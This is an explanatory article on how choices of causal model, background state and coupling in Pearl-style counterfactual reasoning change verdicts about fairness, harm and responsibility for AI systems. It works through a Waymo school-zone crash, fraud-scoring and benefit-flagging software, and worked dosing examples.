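# How the choice of background explanation changes counterfactual verdicts about AI responsibility

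## How a counterfactual verdict is computed

A counterfactual verdict is a judgment about one actual case that depends on what would have happened had something been different. Many judgments about AI have this form. Someone who calls a loan refusal discriminatory usually means that the bank's software would have approved the same applicant had she belonged to another group. Someone who blames a driverless car for an injury usually means that the pedestrian would have been unhurt with a different driver. Nobody can observe these alternatives, so people infer them from a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for how each one depends on its causes, and from assumptions about unrecorded circumstances. Two analysts who agree on every recorded fact can therefore reach opposite verdicts if their models or assumptions differ.

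A crash in Santa Monica, California, gives a simple case. At about 8:30 on the morning of January 23, 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation and gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV stopped ahead. She reported minor injuries. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released this account in March.

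Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that its car braked to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, and Waymo presented the difference as a safety benefit. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, did not contest the braking figures. But he argued in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026) that a careful driver would have recognised the risks of a school drop-off and taken extra care before any child came into view. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, is looking into the same point in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opens an evaluation of whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close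 to the school.

The two sides start the counterfactual at different moments. Koopman likens Waymo's argument to the company's NIEON reference model, which represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo applies the model to situations in which another road user does something surprising and the driver must respond. The analysts set the response time using data from human drivers, compute the results of braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and credit the reference driver with the best of the three. Kusano and colleagues concede that no real driver performs at this level, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road. The standard is therefore demanding for reactions, but it doesn't cover how fast the car should have been going when the girl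 appeared.

### The parts of a causal model

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the standard definition, which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal model, or structural causal model in full, has four parts. There are observed variables, the quantities that the model explains, such as a decision or an injury. There are background variables, unobserved factors that the model takes as given. Each observed variable has a function that computes its value from its direct causes and its own background factors:

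v ← f(pa, u)

Here pa stands for the observed variables that directly cause v (its "parents"), and u for the background variables. The last part is a probability distribution over the background variables. Researchers call observed variables endogenous and background variables exogenous, and they usually draw the model as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice. The background variables are the numbers on the dice, which nobody sees. The observed variables are their sum and difference. If the sum is 2 and the difference is 0, both dice must show 1. If we know only that the difference is 0, six pairs fit, from two ones to two sixes.

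A background explanation consists of a causal model and values, or probabilities, for its background variables that would produce what was observed. As in the dice example, a case can have one background explanation or several even when everybody accepts the same model. In the Santa Monica crash, people also disagree about the model. Waymo's comparison takes the approach speed of 17 mph as given, while Koopman treats approach speed as a variable with its own causes, including the children and double-parked cars that a driver could see from further back.

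### Three levels of causal question

A causal model can be used to answer questions at three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues call Pearl's causal hierarchy. The lowest level, association, is about how seeing one thing changes what to expect of another. The second, intervention, is about what happens if someone acts. The highest, the counterfactual, is about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that questions about interventions are typically about the future, while counterfactual questions are about events that have already occurred.

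A roll of two dice shows the difference between the lower two levels, observation and intervention. Anyone who learns that the sum is 2 can be certain that the difference is 0, because both dice must show 1. But if someone writes down 2 as the sum regardless of what the dice show, the chance of a zero difference stays at 1 in 6, because writing the number doesn't affect the dice.

Bareinboim and colleagues also construct a medical example in which the three levels give different answers about one drug. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors cannot see resistance, but they mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom are resistant in this population.

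| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share of patients survive among those who took the drug, and among those who did not? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everyone took it, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of the patients who went without it and died, what share would have lived had they taken it? | About 2% |

The survival records make the drug look excellent because the doctors were giving it to the people it helps. Prescribing it to everyone would be disastrous. A family that blames a death on the failure to prescribe it would be wrong about 98% of the time, which the other two rows don't show. An experiment could establish the middle row but could not directly establish the bottom one, because nobody can rerun a trial on the same people to see how they fare without the treatment they had, as *The Three Layer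 Causal Hierarchy* points out. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never settle questions at higher levels, so a counterfactual verdict needs assumptions as well as data.

### Infer, change, recompute

The standard way to answer a counterfactual question has three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, go through them with an example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority uses software that predicts from a person's income how likely that person is to have committed fraud. An auditor wants to know whether the software discriminates by nationality. The auditor's causal model has two observed variables: nationality N, which is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and income I, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule for income is

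I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U

where U is a background variable that stands for everything else that affects a person's income. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, and the software puts his probability of fraud at 0.2.

1. Infer the background from the facts. Bob's record gives 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.2 + U, so his U is 0.2.
2. Change one thing. The auditor sets N to 0 and leaves Bob's U and the rule for income alone.
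3. Recompute. Bob's income as an immigrant would be 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The auditor then runs the software on the imagined Bob, an immigrant with an income of 0.7. If the predicted probability of fraud is still 0.2, the software has treated Bob fairly by this test. If the probability rises, the software has penalised him for an income that, under the auditor's model, he would have had only because of his nationality.

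Bob's record determines his U exactly. More often, the facts are consistent with several background states, and the first step assigns each a probability. The 2% in the drug example comes from such a probability. Of all patients, 48.3% went untreated and died, and 1.05% went untreated, died and were resistant. A patient who died untreated therefore had a chance of 1.05/48.3, or about 2.2%, of being resistant. The second step gives that patient the drug. In the third step, only resistant patients survive, so the chance that the drug would have saved the patient is also about 2.2%.

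Omitting a step changes which question the procedure answers. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes that without the change, the procedure answers questions of association, and without the inference from the facts, it answers questions of intervention. The inference makes the answer specific to Bob; without it, the auditor would learn only what immigrants earn in general.

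Verdicts on fairness, harm and responsibility all use this procedure. Judging fairness means changing a person's group, recomputing whatever the group affects, and checking whether the decision stays the same. Judging harm means comparing how someone fared with how that person would have fared otherwise. Civil courts do this when they ask whether the injury would probably not have occurred without the defendant's action. Judging responsibility means changing what one agent did and recomputing the outcome. Some versions also keep chosen other facts as they actually were, as in Joseph Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause, which *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) restates.

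The observed facts alone are never enough to compute a counterfactual verdict. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing the commitments of AI agents, therefore requires a structural model as well as the facts before anyone draws a conclusion about responsibility.

### Where a choice enters

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) argues that no causal model captures relations in the world completely objectively, and that one thing can depend on another in one model but not in a different one. Someone therefore has to choose the model, which involves choices at five points.

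The first step is to choose the variables and the arrows between them. Valério and colleagues remark that Bob's imagined income would change with the graph or the functions. Suppose a second auditor thinks nationality has no effect on income and removes the arrow between them. Bob's income then stays at 0.9 whatever his nationality, so software that uses only income must give him the same score and automatically passes the test. With the arrow in place, the same software fails if it treats an income of 0.7 as more suspicious than one of 0.9.

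The rules also include a coupling, which is easy to miss. It is the assumed link between one individual's outcomes under two alternatives, of which we only ever observe one. The coupling in the auditor's rule is that whatever raises Bob's income above the average local's would raise it equally far above the average immigrant's. Suppose we keep the rule for locals but change the rule for immigrants to I = 0.5 − U. If U follows a bell curve centred on zero, immigrants' incomes have exactly the same distribution as before, so we could not distinguish the two rules with any number of income records. But Bob's income as an immigrant would now be 0.3. Most people would doubt that the traits that raise a local's income would lower an immigrant's, and they are probably right, but their doubt doesn't come from the records.

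Researchers disagree about whether such a link must exist. Pearl holds that adding unobserved variables can turn any probabilistic causal model into a deterministic one, in which each person has a definite outcome under each alternative. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) traces the long dispute between Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid to the status of those variables, and works out how to evaluate counterfactuals when no realistic variables of that kind exist.

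People who share a model can still fill in the unrecorded circumstances differently, so the background state is a separate choice. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts that Halpern and Pearl define actual causes relative to both a model and a context, which is one particular setting of the background variables. In the Santa Monica crash, the context includes what the girl was doing before she emerged. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the regulator, asked Waymo to release its video partly for that reason, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). If the girl was visible earlier, even a driver who only reacted would have had more time.

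Someone must also decide what stays fixed when one thing changes. In the standard method, the background stays the same and the change overrides a rule. For example, the auditor sets Bob's nationality directly and leaves his background, U, as it was. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) contrasts this with an approach that keeps the rules intact and explains the change by a different background.

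The last choice is the baseline, the alternative to compare with the actual action or state. Waymo's baseline is an attentive driver who is going 17 mph when he encounters the girl. Koopman's is a driver who had already slowed down or, as he told Axios, had taken a different route.

This rough calculation assumes that every driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph then takes about 1.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres. A car at 17 mph covers the two-metre difference in roughly a quarter of a second, so reacting that much sooner would account for the whole advantage Waymo reports.

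A second comparison could use a driver with the slower, human reaction who approaches at 10 mph. With a reaction time of one second, this driver would start braking about three metres further from the girl than the human driver in Waymo's comparison. The car would then need only about 1.2 metres to stop, so it would not reach her. Waymo's car injured the girl less severely than the driver in Waymo's comparison would have, but it hit her when the driver at 10 mph would not have. Koopman names no speed, so 10 mph is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the girl steps out when the car is the same distance away.

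## Why the same data can support opposite verdicts

More evidence, such as video showing when the girl first came into view, could settle part of the dispute over the Santa Monica crash. But some counterfactual disagreements would remain even with perfect records and unlimited experiments. The simplest example involves only an action, an outcome and a coin.

### The hidden coin

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to flag some claims for extra review. Half of the people whose claims are flagged fall behind on their rent, and so do half of the people whose claims are not. To find out whether flags cause people to fall behind, the agency has the system flag claims at random for a year, and both figures stay at 50%. The system flagged Maria's claim, and she fell behind. Would she have kept up with her rent if the system had not flagged her claim?

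Let F be 1 for a flag and Y be 1 for falling behind. U is a hidden fair coin that stands for everything else about the claimant. Two causal models, among others, fit all of the agency's data:

Model A: Y = U

Model B: Y = F if U = 1, and Y = 1 − F if U = 0

In model A, the coin alone determines the outcome. In model B, the coin determines whether the outcome matches the action or opposes it, so half of all claimants fall behind only if they are flagged and the other half only if they are not. Something like model B could happen in practice, because a review might delay one person's payments but lead a caseworker to discover that the agency has been underpaying another.

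| Hidden coin | Model A, flag | Model A, no flag | Model B, flag | Model B, no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 1 | Behind | Behind | Behind | Keeps up |
| U = 0 | Keeps up | Keeps up | Keeps up | Behind |

Each column contains one "behind", so half of the claimants fall behind whether the agency flags everybody, nobody or a random share of claims. The frequencies therefore fit both models. But the models give different results for Maria. She was flagged and fell behind, so her U is 1 in both. Without the flag, she would still have fallen behind in model A but would have kept up in model B.

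Bareinboim and colleagues apply the same pair of models to a patient who took a treatment and died. Without the treatment, the patient would certainly have died in one model and certainly have survived in the other.

The data also fit answers in between. If a share q of claimants behave as in model B and the rest as in model A, the frequencies are still 50% and 50%, and the probability that Maria would have kept up without the flag is q. In other cases the frequencies can usefully narrow the range for such a probability, but here they allow anything from 0 to 100%.

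### Alice and the higher dose

When outcomes come in degrees, the same problem appears as a disagreement about size. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a randomised trial with doses from 0 to 10. At dose t, patients' health follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around the average

m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14)

Average health is 7.82 at dose 4 and 9.75 at dose 6. Alice took dose 4 and her health was 5, 2.82 below the average for that dose. Only about one patient in 400 does as badly. The trial shows that the average patient would gain 1.93 from moving to dose 6, but not what Alice would gain.

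The obvious rule is that health equals the average for the dose plus a personal factor:

Y = m(T) + U

Here T is the dose. Alice's U is 5 − 7.82 = −2.82, so her health at dose 6 would be 9.75 − 2.82, or about 6.9. This model is rank-preserving, which means that everyone keeps the same place in the health ranking at every dose, so Alice would still be among the least healthy 1 in 400.

De Lara then changes the rule so that U counts with the opposite sign at doses above 5. A bell curve is symmetric, so health has the same distribution at every dose as before, and the trial's results don't change. Alice's U is still −2.82, but her health at dose 6 would now be 9.75 + 2.82, or about 12.6. The least healthy patients at dose 4 would be the healthiest at dose 6, which makes this model rank-reversing.

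The two models differ only in their coupling. A trial produces two lists of results, one from patients who took dose 4 and one from patients who took dose 6. A coupling pairs each result on one list with a result on the other, as if both belonged to the same person. The rank-preserving model pairs the worst result on one list with the worst on the other, and the rank-reversing model pairs the worst with the best. No patient is on both lists, so the pairing has to come from outside the trial data. The reversed income rule for Bob, the local taxpayer in the earlier example, also paired worst with best.

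In a third model of De Lara's, a person's results at two doses are loosely paired. They are correlated, but the correlation weakens as the doses get further apart, and is about 0.61 for doses 4 and 6. Under this model, Alice's health at dose 6 would be around 8.0, give or take 0.8.

The last two columns of this table follow from De Lara's equations, with a health score of 8 as an arbitrary threshold for recovery.

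| Coupling | Alice's health at dose 6 | Chance that she would have recovered | Patients who would be worse off at dose 6 than at dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-preserving | 6.9 | 0% | None |
| Correlation of 0.61 | About 8.0 | 52% | 1.5% |
| Rank-reversing | 12.6 | 100% | 17% |

Although the trial data are the same in every row, the choice of coupling determines whether dosing software would have prevented Alice's recovery by picking dose 4 for her. It also determines whether raising everyone's dose from 4 to 6 would harm nobody or one patient in six.

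### Splitting a model into evidence and choice

An ordinary equation mixes claims that a trial can test with claims that it can't, and De Lara points out that this makes it hard to change one kind without disturbing the other. If an analyst doubles m(t) in the rank-preserving rule, the model no longer fits the trial, but it still pairs the worst outcomes in one arm with the worst in the other. To get a different coupling, the analyst has to change how U enters the equation, and it is often unclear how to do that.

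De Lara instead describes a model by its canonical representation. For each observed variable, this gives the joint distribution of the values it would take under different settings of its direct causes. In Alice's trial, it includes the joint distribution of the health outcomes a patient would have at each dose. De Lara proves that two causal models give the same answer to every counterfactual question exactly when they have the same canonical representation. The result assumes that the arrows are known and that there are no hidden common causes.

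A further step, which De Lara calls normalization, separates the evidence from the choice:

1. Estimate from the data how to convert a standard score into an outcome for each setting of the causes. A standard score is a position on a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In Alice's trial, a score of e at dose t corresponds to health of m(t) + e.
2. Choose how one person's scores under different settings relate to each other. A correlation of 1 preserves ranks and a correlation of −1 reverses them.
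3. Convert the linked scores back into outcomes.

With enough data, analysts who accept the same arrows will agree on the first step. There is nothing to estimate in the second. If r is the correlation that someone chooses between doses 4 and 6, Alice's expected health at dose 6 is

9.75 − 2.82r

and the whole disagreement is about r. An auditor can therefore see what the analyst assumed, and can try another value without fitting the model again.

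Some background explanations are incoherent, such as one that reverses the ranking between every pair of doses. If the ranking at dose 2 is the reverse of the rankings at doses 4 and 6, then the rankings at doses 4 and 6 must be identical. Rank preservation can hold between every pair, which is one reason to treat it as the more natural default, though that doesn't make it true of Alice.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

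Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such cases are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that almost every causal model has rivals that match it on all the facts at one level (association or intervention) but differ from it on some question at a higher level. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem covers models with finitely many variables and values and no causal loops, and it requires very few other assumptions.

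Maria's case gives an idea of why. In model A, some claimants would fall behind with or without a flag, and others would keep up either way. If we swap the no-flag outcomes of one claimant of each kind and leave their outcomes with a flag alone, the totals stay the same, but each person's outcome now depends on the flag. Doing this for every such pair turns model A into model B. The proof uses a similar swap between background states, made with a small probability, and it works as long as the variables have some non-trivial probabilistic relationship.

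Experiments do sometimes settle every counterfactual. If a light always comes on when someone presses a switch and never otherwise, there is no leftover variation to pair up. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives fully deterministic models as a simple example. It also shows that observation alone never determines the results of all possible experiments, whatever the model. Another exception arises in models where an outcome can remain random even when all its causes are fixed. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) finds that in such models the three levels give the same probabilities for some questions about a language model.

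The theorem also leaves many counterfactual questions answerable. It guarantees that rival explanations disagree about some counterfactual question, which may not be the one being asked. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, identify exactly which causal questions lower-level information can answer once the causal diagram is known.

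For example, in both models, 50% of the claimants whom the system flagged at random would have fallen behind without a flag. But among the flagged claimants who did fall behind, the share who would have done so without a flag is 100% in model A and 0% in model B. Unlike the first figure, the second takes the outcome into account. Complaints about harm nearly always do too, since people complain after something has gone wrong.

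### What experiments can settle

An experiment can often show which way a causal arrow points. Bareinboim and colleagues describe three yes-or-no variables, X, Z and Y, each copying its neighbour with occasional errors. The records would look the same whether the copying ran from X through Z to Y or from Y through Z to X. Suppose each copy is wrong 10% of the time. If an experimenter sets X to 1, Y will be 1 in 82% of cases when the copying starts from X but in only 50% when it starts from Y, so one experiment is enough to tell which model is right.

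Experiments can also expose confounding, where an unmeasured common cause distorts an apparent effect. Another example from Bareinboim and colleagues has four equally large groups of patients. Two groups recover with or without treatment and one never recovers. The fourth recovers only with treatment, but its members never take it. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so the treatment looks useless. A trial would show that 75% recover if everyone takes it and 50% if nobody does.

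*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* turns this kind of test into a procedure. The procedure starts with all the candidate models that fit the observations, runs an experiment for which they predict different results, discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong, and repeats. It stops when no experiment within a set cost would distinguish between the remaining candidates.

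The researchers applied the procedure to networks that classify images of three handwritten digits, where ink colour is correlated with digit size. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from labels based on shape 26% of the time. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was responding to. Its guarantee holds only if the true model is among the candidates. When the true model was not among them, the procedure could issue a wrong certificate without warning, and 20 further random tests detected 69% of these wrong certificates.

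Researchers can learn more from these tests than from a medical trial because they can give the same network the same image again with one change. They see the outcomes with and without the change for a single case, so they don't have to assume which outcomes go together. The agency can do this with its flagging software, but not with Maria. If it removes the flag from her next claim, her circumstances will have changed, especially since she is now behind on her rent.

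With people, then, even a perfect experiment cannot determine the coupling. In fairness cases, the arrows may be untestable too, because many researchers doubt that anyone could randomise a characteristic such as race or sex. De Lara treats this as a separate problem. Even if an experimenter could assign race at random, nobody would see how the same person would have fared with a different one.

### Assumptions that leave only one answer

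Researchers usually get a single answer by restricting the form of the rules. The most popular restriction is additive noise, in which each variable is a function of its causes plus a background term. Alice's first rule has this form, so once we know her dose and health, we can calculate her U exactly, and the coupling has to preserve ranks.

Additive noise is partly testable because the background term adds the same amount of variation whatever the causes are. If health varied more at high doses than at low ones, the trial would refute the rule. But passing this test is not evidence for rank preservation, since the rank-reversing rule fits the same trial equally well. De Lara observes that work on counterfactual fairness, the kind of test applied to Bob, often adopts additive noise by default without discussing what it implies for individuals.

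Requiring mechanisms to be monotone is a weaker restriction. A higher value of U must never lower the outcome, whatever values the causes take, but it can raise the outcome more in some circumstances than in others. The coupling still preserves ranks, so a woman taller than 89% of women would have been taller than 89% of men had she been a man.

For Maria, this assumption selects model A. If ranks stay the same and half of the claimants fall behind either way, the same people must fall behind with a flag as without one. The assumption clears the system by ruling out in advance that a review could hurt some claimants and help others, which is what Maria and the agency would be arguing about.

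Monotone rules also fail in some physical systems. When a robot pushes a door, the same small hidden disturbance can help or hinder depending on the angle of contact. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, ask what could replace monotonicity in such systems. They give a pair of models in which X and U are independent and follow the same symmetric bell curve:

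Model M: Y = U if X is positive, and Y = −U if X is negative

Model M′: Y = U

The models produce identical data. Suppose X is 1 and Y is 2, so that U is 2 in both models. Had X been −1, Y would have been −2 in model M and 2 in model M′. We can recover U exactly from the facts in each model, but that isn't enough to determine what Y would have been.

Tan and colleagues therefore add a condition on rival models. If we match each value of U in one model with the value that produces the same outcome in the other, the matching must be the same in every context. M and M′ fail this condition because 2 matches 2 when X is positive and −2 when X is negative. When two models meet the condition, they differ only in how they label the same hidden circumstances, a relationship that Chen and Du's *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) had already studied. Tan and colleagues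 prove that such models agree on every counterfactual.

They also consider a shortcut, splitting a process into phases and assuming a monotone rule within each, but this fails if the phase is hidden. Suppose a robot pushes an object, which moves forwards if it sticks and backwards if it slips. The chance of sticking is 80% at the actual angle and 40% at another, and the object stuck. If an object sticks whenever a hidden number between 0 and 1 is below the chance of sticking, the number was below 0.8. The object would have stuck at the other angle only if the number was also below 0.4, which has a 50% chance. Even this figure assumes that the same hidden number governs both cases.

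The condition on translations is much less restrictive than monotonicity, but data can't confirm it. Given any rule with a continuous background variable U, we can reverse the ranks of U in some contexts and not in others to build a rival that fits the data equally well but breaks the condition. M and M′ are rivals of this kind, so the condition can't be used to determine which is right. It gives a single answer only after someone has decided which rivals to exclude.

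### Grounds for choosing a coupling

Tan and colleagues trained a model that allows the effect of U to change direction, and tested it in simulations where they could compute the true counterfactual. On artificial data with abrupt reversals, its average squared error was 0.16, compared with about 0.73 for the other methods they tested. In a simulated door-opening task, it correctly predicted whether the alternative action would succeed 96% of the time across three runs, compared with 71% and 55% for two strong competitors. In a pushing task with few reversals, it was right only 56% of the time, while a simple linear model was right 75% of the time. The right assumption therefore seems to depend on the mechanism, and these results support a coupling in the real world only to the extent that the simulator resembles it.

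For a verdict about one person, the best evidence would usually be knowledge of the mechanism. The agency could search its files for claimants it had been underpaying. If model B is right because reviews help these people, random flags should reduce arrears among them and increase arrears among everyone else. Under model A, flags would make no difference in either group. Recording part of what U stood for makes that part testable, although the same question remains for any variation within the groups.

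Repeating the treatment can help too. If Alice has a stable chronic illness, her doctor could give her dose 4 one month and dose 6 the next. If nothing else about her changed between the months, the results would show how her health at one dose relates to her health at the other. That nothing else changed is also an assumption, but a doctor can check parts of it.

Some couplings are too implausible to accept. Under De Lara's rank-reversing rule, Alice's health would jump from 6.1 at a dose of 4.9 to 11.9 at a dose of 5.1, which few doctors would believe. But ruling out such jumps doesn't establish rank preservation. The model with a correlation of 0.61 has no jump either, and under it Alice has about an even chance of recovering, whereas under the rank-preserving model she would not recover.

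De Lara accepts two common reasons for choosing rank preservation, so long as analysts present it as a choice. It is intuitive, and it is closely related to the pairing that changes people's outcomes least overall. The statistician Philip Dawid would decline to choose. According to De Lara, he called counterfactuals of this kind "metaphysical" and wanted causal analysis to stop at the effects of interventions. On that view, the agency could truthfully report that flags don't change the share of claimants who fall behind, but it would have no answer for Maria.

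## What is held fixed in the imagined alternative

Models A and B give opposite answers about Maria, the claimant who fell behind on her rent after a flag, but in both, the hidden coin that stands for the rest of her circumstances lands the same way in the imagined world without the flag. Pearl's method always holds the background fixed in this way. Backtracking counterfactuals instead let the background change and leave every causal rule intact. In chancy models, a person's background does not determine the outcome, and the outcome is drawn again when its causes change.

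### Breaking a rule or changing the background

Pearl's firing squad example shows how his account differs from backtracking. A court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen fire and the prisoner dies. The captain signals if and only if the court gives the order, each rifleman fires if and only if the captain signals, and one shot is enough to kill. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had not fired?

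On Pearl's account, the court's order is part of the background, so it stays fixed. The first rifleman's rule breaks, as if his rifle had jammed, so the second rifleman still fires and the prisoner still dies. *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, by Julius von Kügelgen, Abdirisak Mohamed and Beckers, formalises the other reading, which keeps all the rules intact. The first rifleman then holds his fire only if the captain gave no signal, and the captain gives no signal only if the court gave no order. The second rifleman therefore holds his fire too, and the prisoner lives.

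Backtracking rarely leads to one alternative so neatly. Take three quantities with the rules

X = U₁, Y = X + U₂, Z = X + Y + U₃

and suppose that X is 1, Y is 2 and Z is 2. The background values must then be 1, 1 and −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? On Pearl's account X stays at 1, so Z would have been 3. If the rules stay intact, Y could have reached 3 because U₂ was 2, and Z would again have been 3. But it could also have done so because U₁ was 2, which makes X equal to 2 and Z equal to 4. Any mixture of the two changes would work as well.

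To choose between them, the analyst has to state how probable each alternative background is, given the actual one. If these probabilities follow independent bell curves centred on the actual values, the expected value of Z is

3 + r/(1 + r)

where r is the variance the analyst allows U₁, divided by the variance allowed to U₂. An analyst who thinks that U₁ could hardly have been different gets Pearl's answer of 3, and one who thinks that of U₂ gets 4. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proves that when the facts determine the background exactly, as they do here, some choice of alternative background always reproduces Pearl's answer.

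Maria's case also needs a similarity rule. The psychologists Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp proposed a simple one, in which each background factor keeps its actual value with probability s and otherwise takes a newly drawn one. The chance that Maria would have kept up without the flag is then (1 − s)/2 in model A and (1 + s)/2 in model B. These are Pearl's answers, 0 and 1, when s is 1, but both are one half when s is 0, and what actually happened to Maria then does not affect the answer.

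Backtracking is a poor guide to who caused what. Suppose a drummer at the execution drums whenever the captain signals. By the same reasoning as for the rifleman, the prisoner would have lived if the drummer had been silent, even though drumming doesn't kill anyone. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* proves more generally that two models with different arrows give identical backtracking answers if their observed variables depend on the background in the same way overall. Backtracking also can't be used to work out what would have happened if the rifleman had ignored the signal, because the rules don't allow him to ignore it.

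Its inventors therefore offer it as a complement to Pearl's account, mainly for diagnosis, where the question is how a different result could have come about. Experiments suggest that ordinary people make a similar distinction. They are more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event. Most don't when asked about its effects, which are the main concern of questions about harm and responsibility.

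### Drawing the outcome again

Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, starts with a patient who goes untreated and does not recover. Treatment works for some patients but not others. In a deterministic model, it is settled whether she would have recovered with treatment, even if nobody can find out, whereas in a chancy model both outcomes remain possible.

The calculation keeps an outcome as it actually was if all of its causes are the same in the imagined world. If any cause differs, the outcome is drawn again at random, using the probability the model gives it under the new causes. The flag is one of the causes of Maria's arrears, so her outcome is drawn again in a world without the flag. Half of the claimants without a flag keep up with their rent, so if the model omits no causes, the chance that she would have kept up is one half.

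| Account | What stays the same | What changes | Chance that Maria would have kept up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl's | The background | The rule for the flag | 0 in model A, 1 in model B |
| Backtracking | All the rules | The background | (1 − s)/2 in model A, (1 + s)/2 in model B |
| Chancy, with no causes omitted | The rules, and any outcome whose causes are the same | Outcomes whose causes differ | 1/2 |

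Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern developed a chancy account at about the same time. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers proves that their account gives the same probabilities as a deterministic model in which a person's outcomes under different causes are independent of each other. In the agency's case, such a model divides claimants into four equal groups: those who fall behind with or without a flag, those who never do, those who do so only with a flag, and those who do so only without one. Maria must belong to the first or the third group, which are equally likely. So the chancy account also amounts to a choice of coupling. The justification for this choice is that once a model contains every real cause, nothing else could link the two outcomes.

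An example from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, which Beckers discusses, makes this attractive. Someone must play Russian roulette with one of two guns, each loaded with a single bullet. One has six chambers and the other seven. Suppose the player spins the six-chamber gun, fires and dies. If the spins are separate random events, the chance that the other gun would also have killed him is 1/7. A coupling that preserves ranks assumes that he has the same luck with either gun, so it gives 6/7, which few people would accept.

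Alice, the patient who did badly on dose 4, is a harder case. The chancy account sets the correlation between her results at the two doses to zero, so on that account her health at dose 6 would have been about 9.75, the average for that dose, with a 96% chance of reaching the recovery threshold of 8. That is reasonable if her poor result was bad luck. But if she has a chronic illness, the account treats her as an average patient only because the model leaves the illness out.

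### Fairness and recourse in the tax example

Suppose the tax authority's software flags everyone with an income below 0.8 for a fraud investigation. Ana is an immigrant with an income of 0.7, so her U is 0.2 under the auditor's rule, I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U. Bob, the local with an income of 0.9, has the same U. On Pearl's account, Ana would have earned 0.9 as a local and the software would not have flagged her, so the software fails the fairness test.

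A backtracking analyst could ask what would have had to be different for the software to clear Ana. Her U could have been 0.3 rather than 0.2, or she could have been a local. If the analyst weights changes in U by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, an increase of 0.1 has about 61% of the weight of no change. If a change of nationality has less weight than that, the most plausible explanation of the flag is that Ana earned too little. If it has more, the most plausible explanation is that she is an immigrant. Only the second explanation sounds like discrimination, even though the software and Ana's record are the same in both cases.

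An analyst can also rule out some changes. In *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, de Aguas and Jullum (2026) have the analyst list the background factors that may differ and hold the rest at their actual values. No explanation of Ana's flag can mention nationality if only U is on the list, and every explanation must mention it if only nationality is. The list can also be too short to give any answer. For example, if only nationality may differ, an immigrant with an income of 0.5 would have earned 0.7 as a local, and the software would still have flagged her. De Aguas and Jullum note that observational data don't generally determine how to pair actual backgrounds with alternative ones, and they suggest varying the similarity measure when no single choice is defensible.

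An analyst can hold nationality fixed and still detect discrimination by comparing what people in different groups would have to change to get a favorable decision. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) build fairness tests this way, holding characteristics such as race, ethnicity and birthplace fixed and varying only what a person could change. They doubt that it makes sense to imagine changing someone's race, because these census categories partly define one another and it is unclear what changing one alone would mean.

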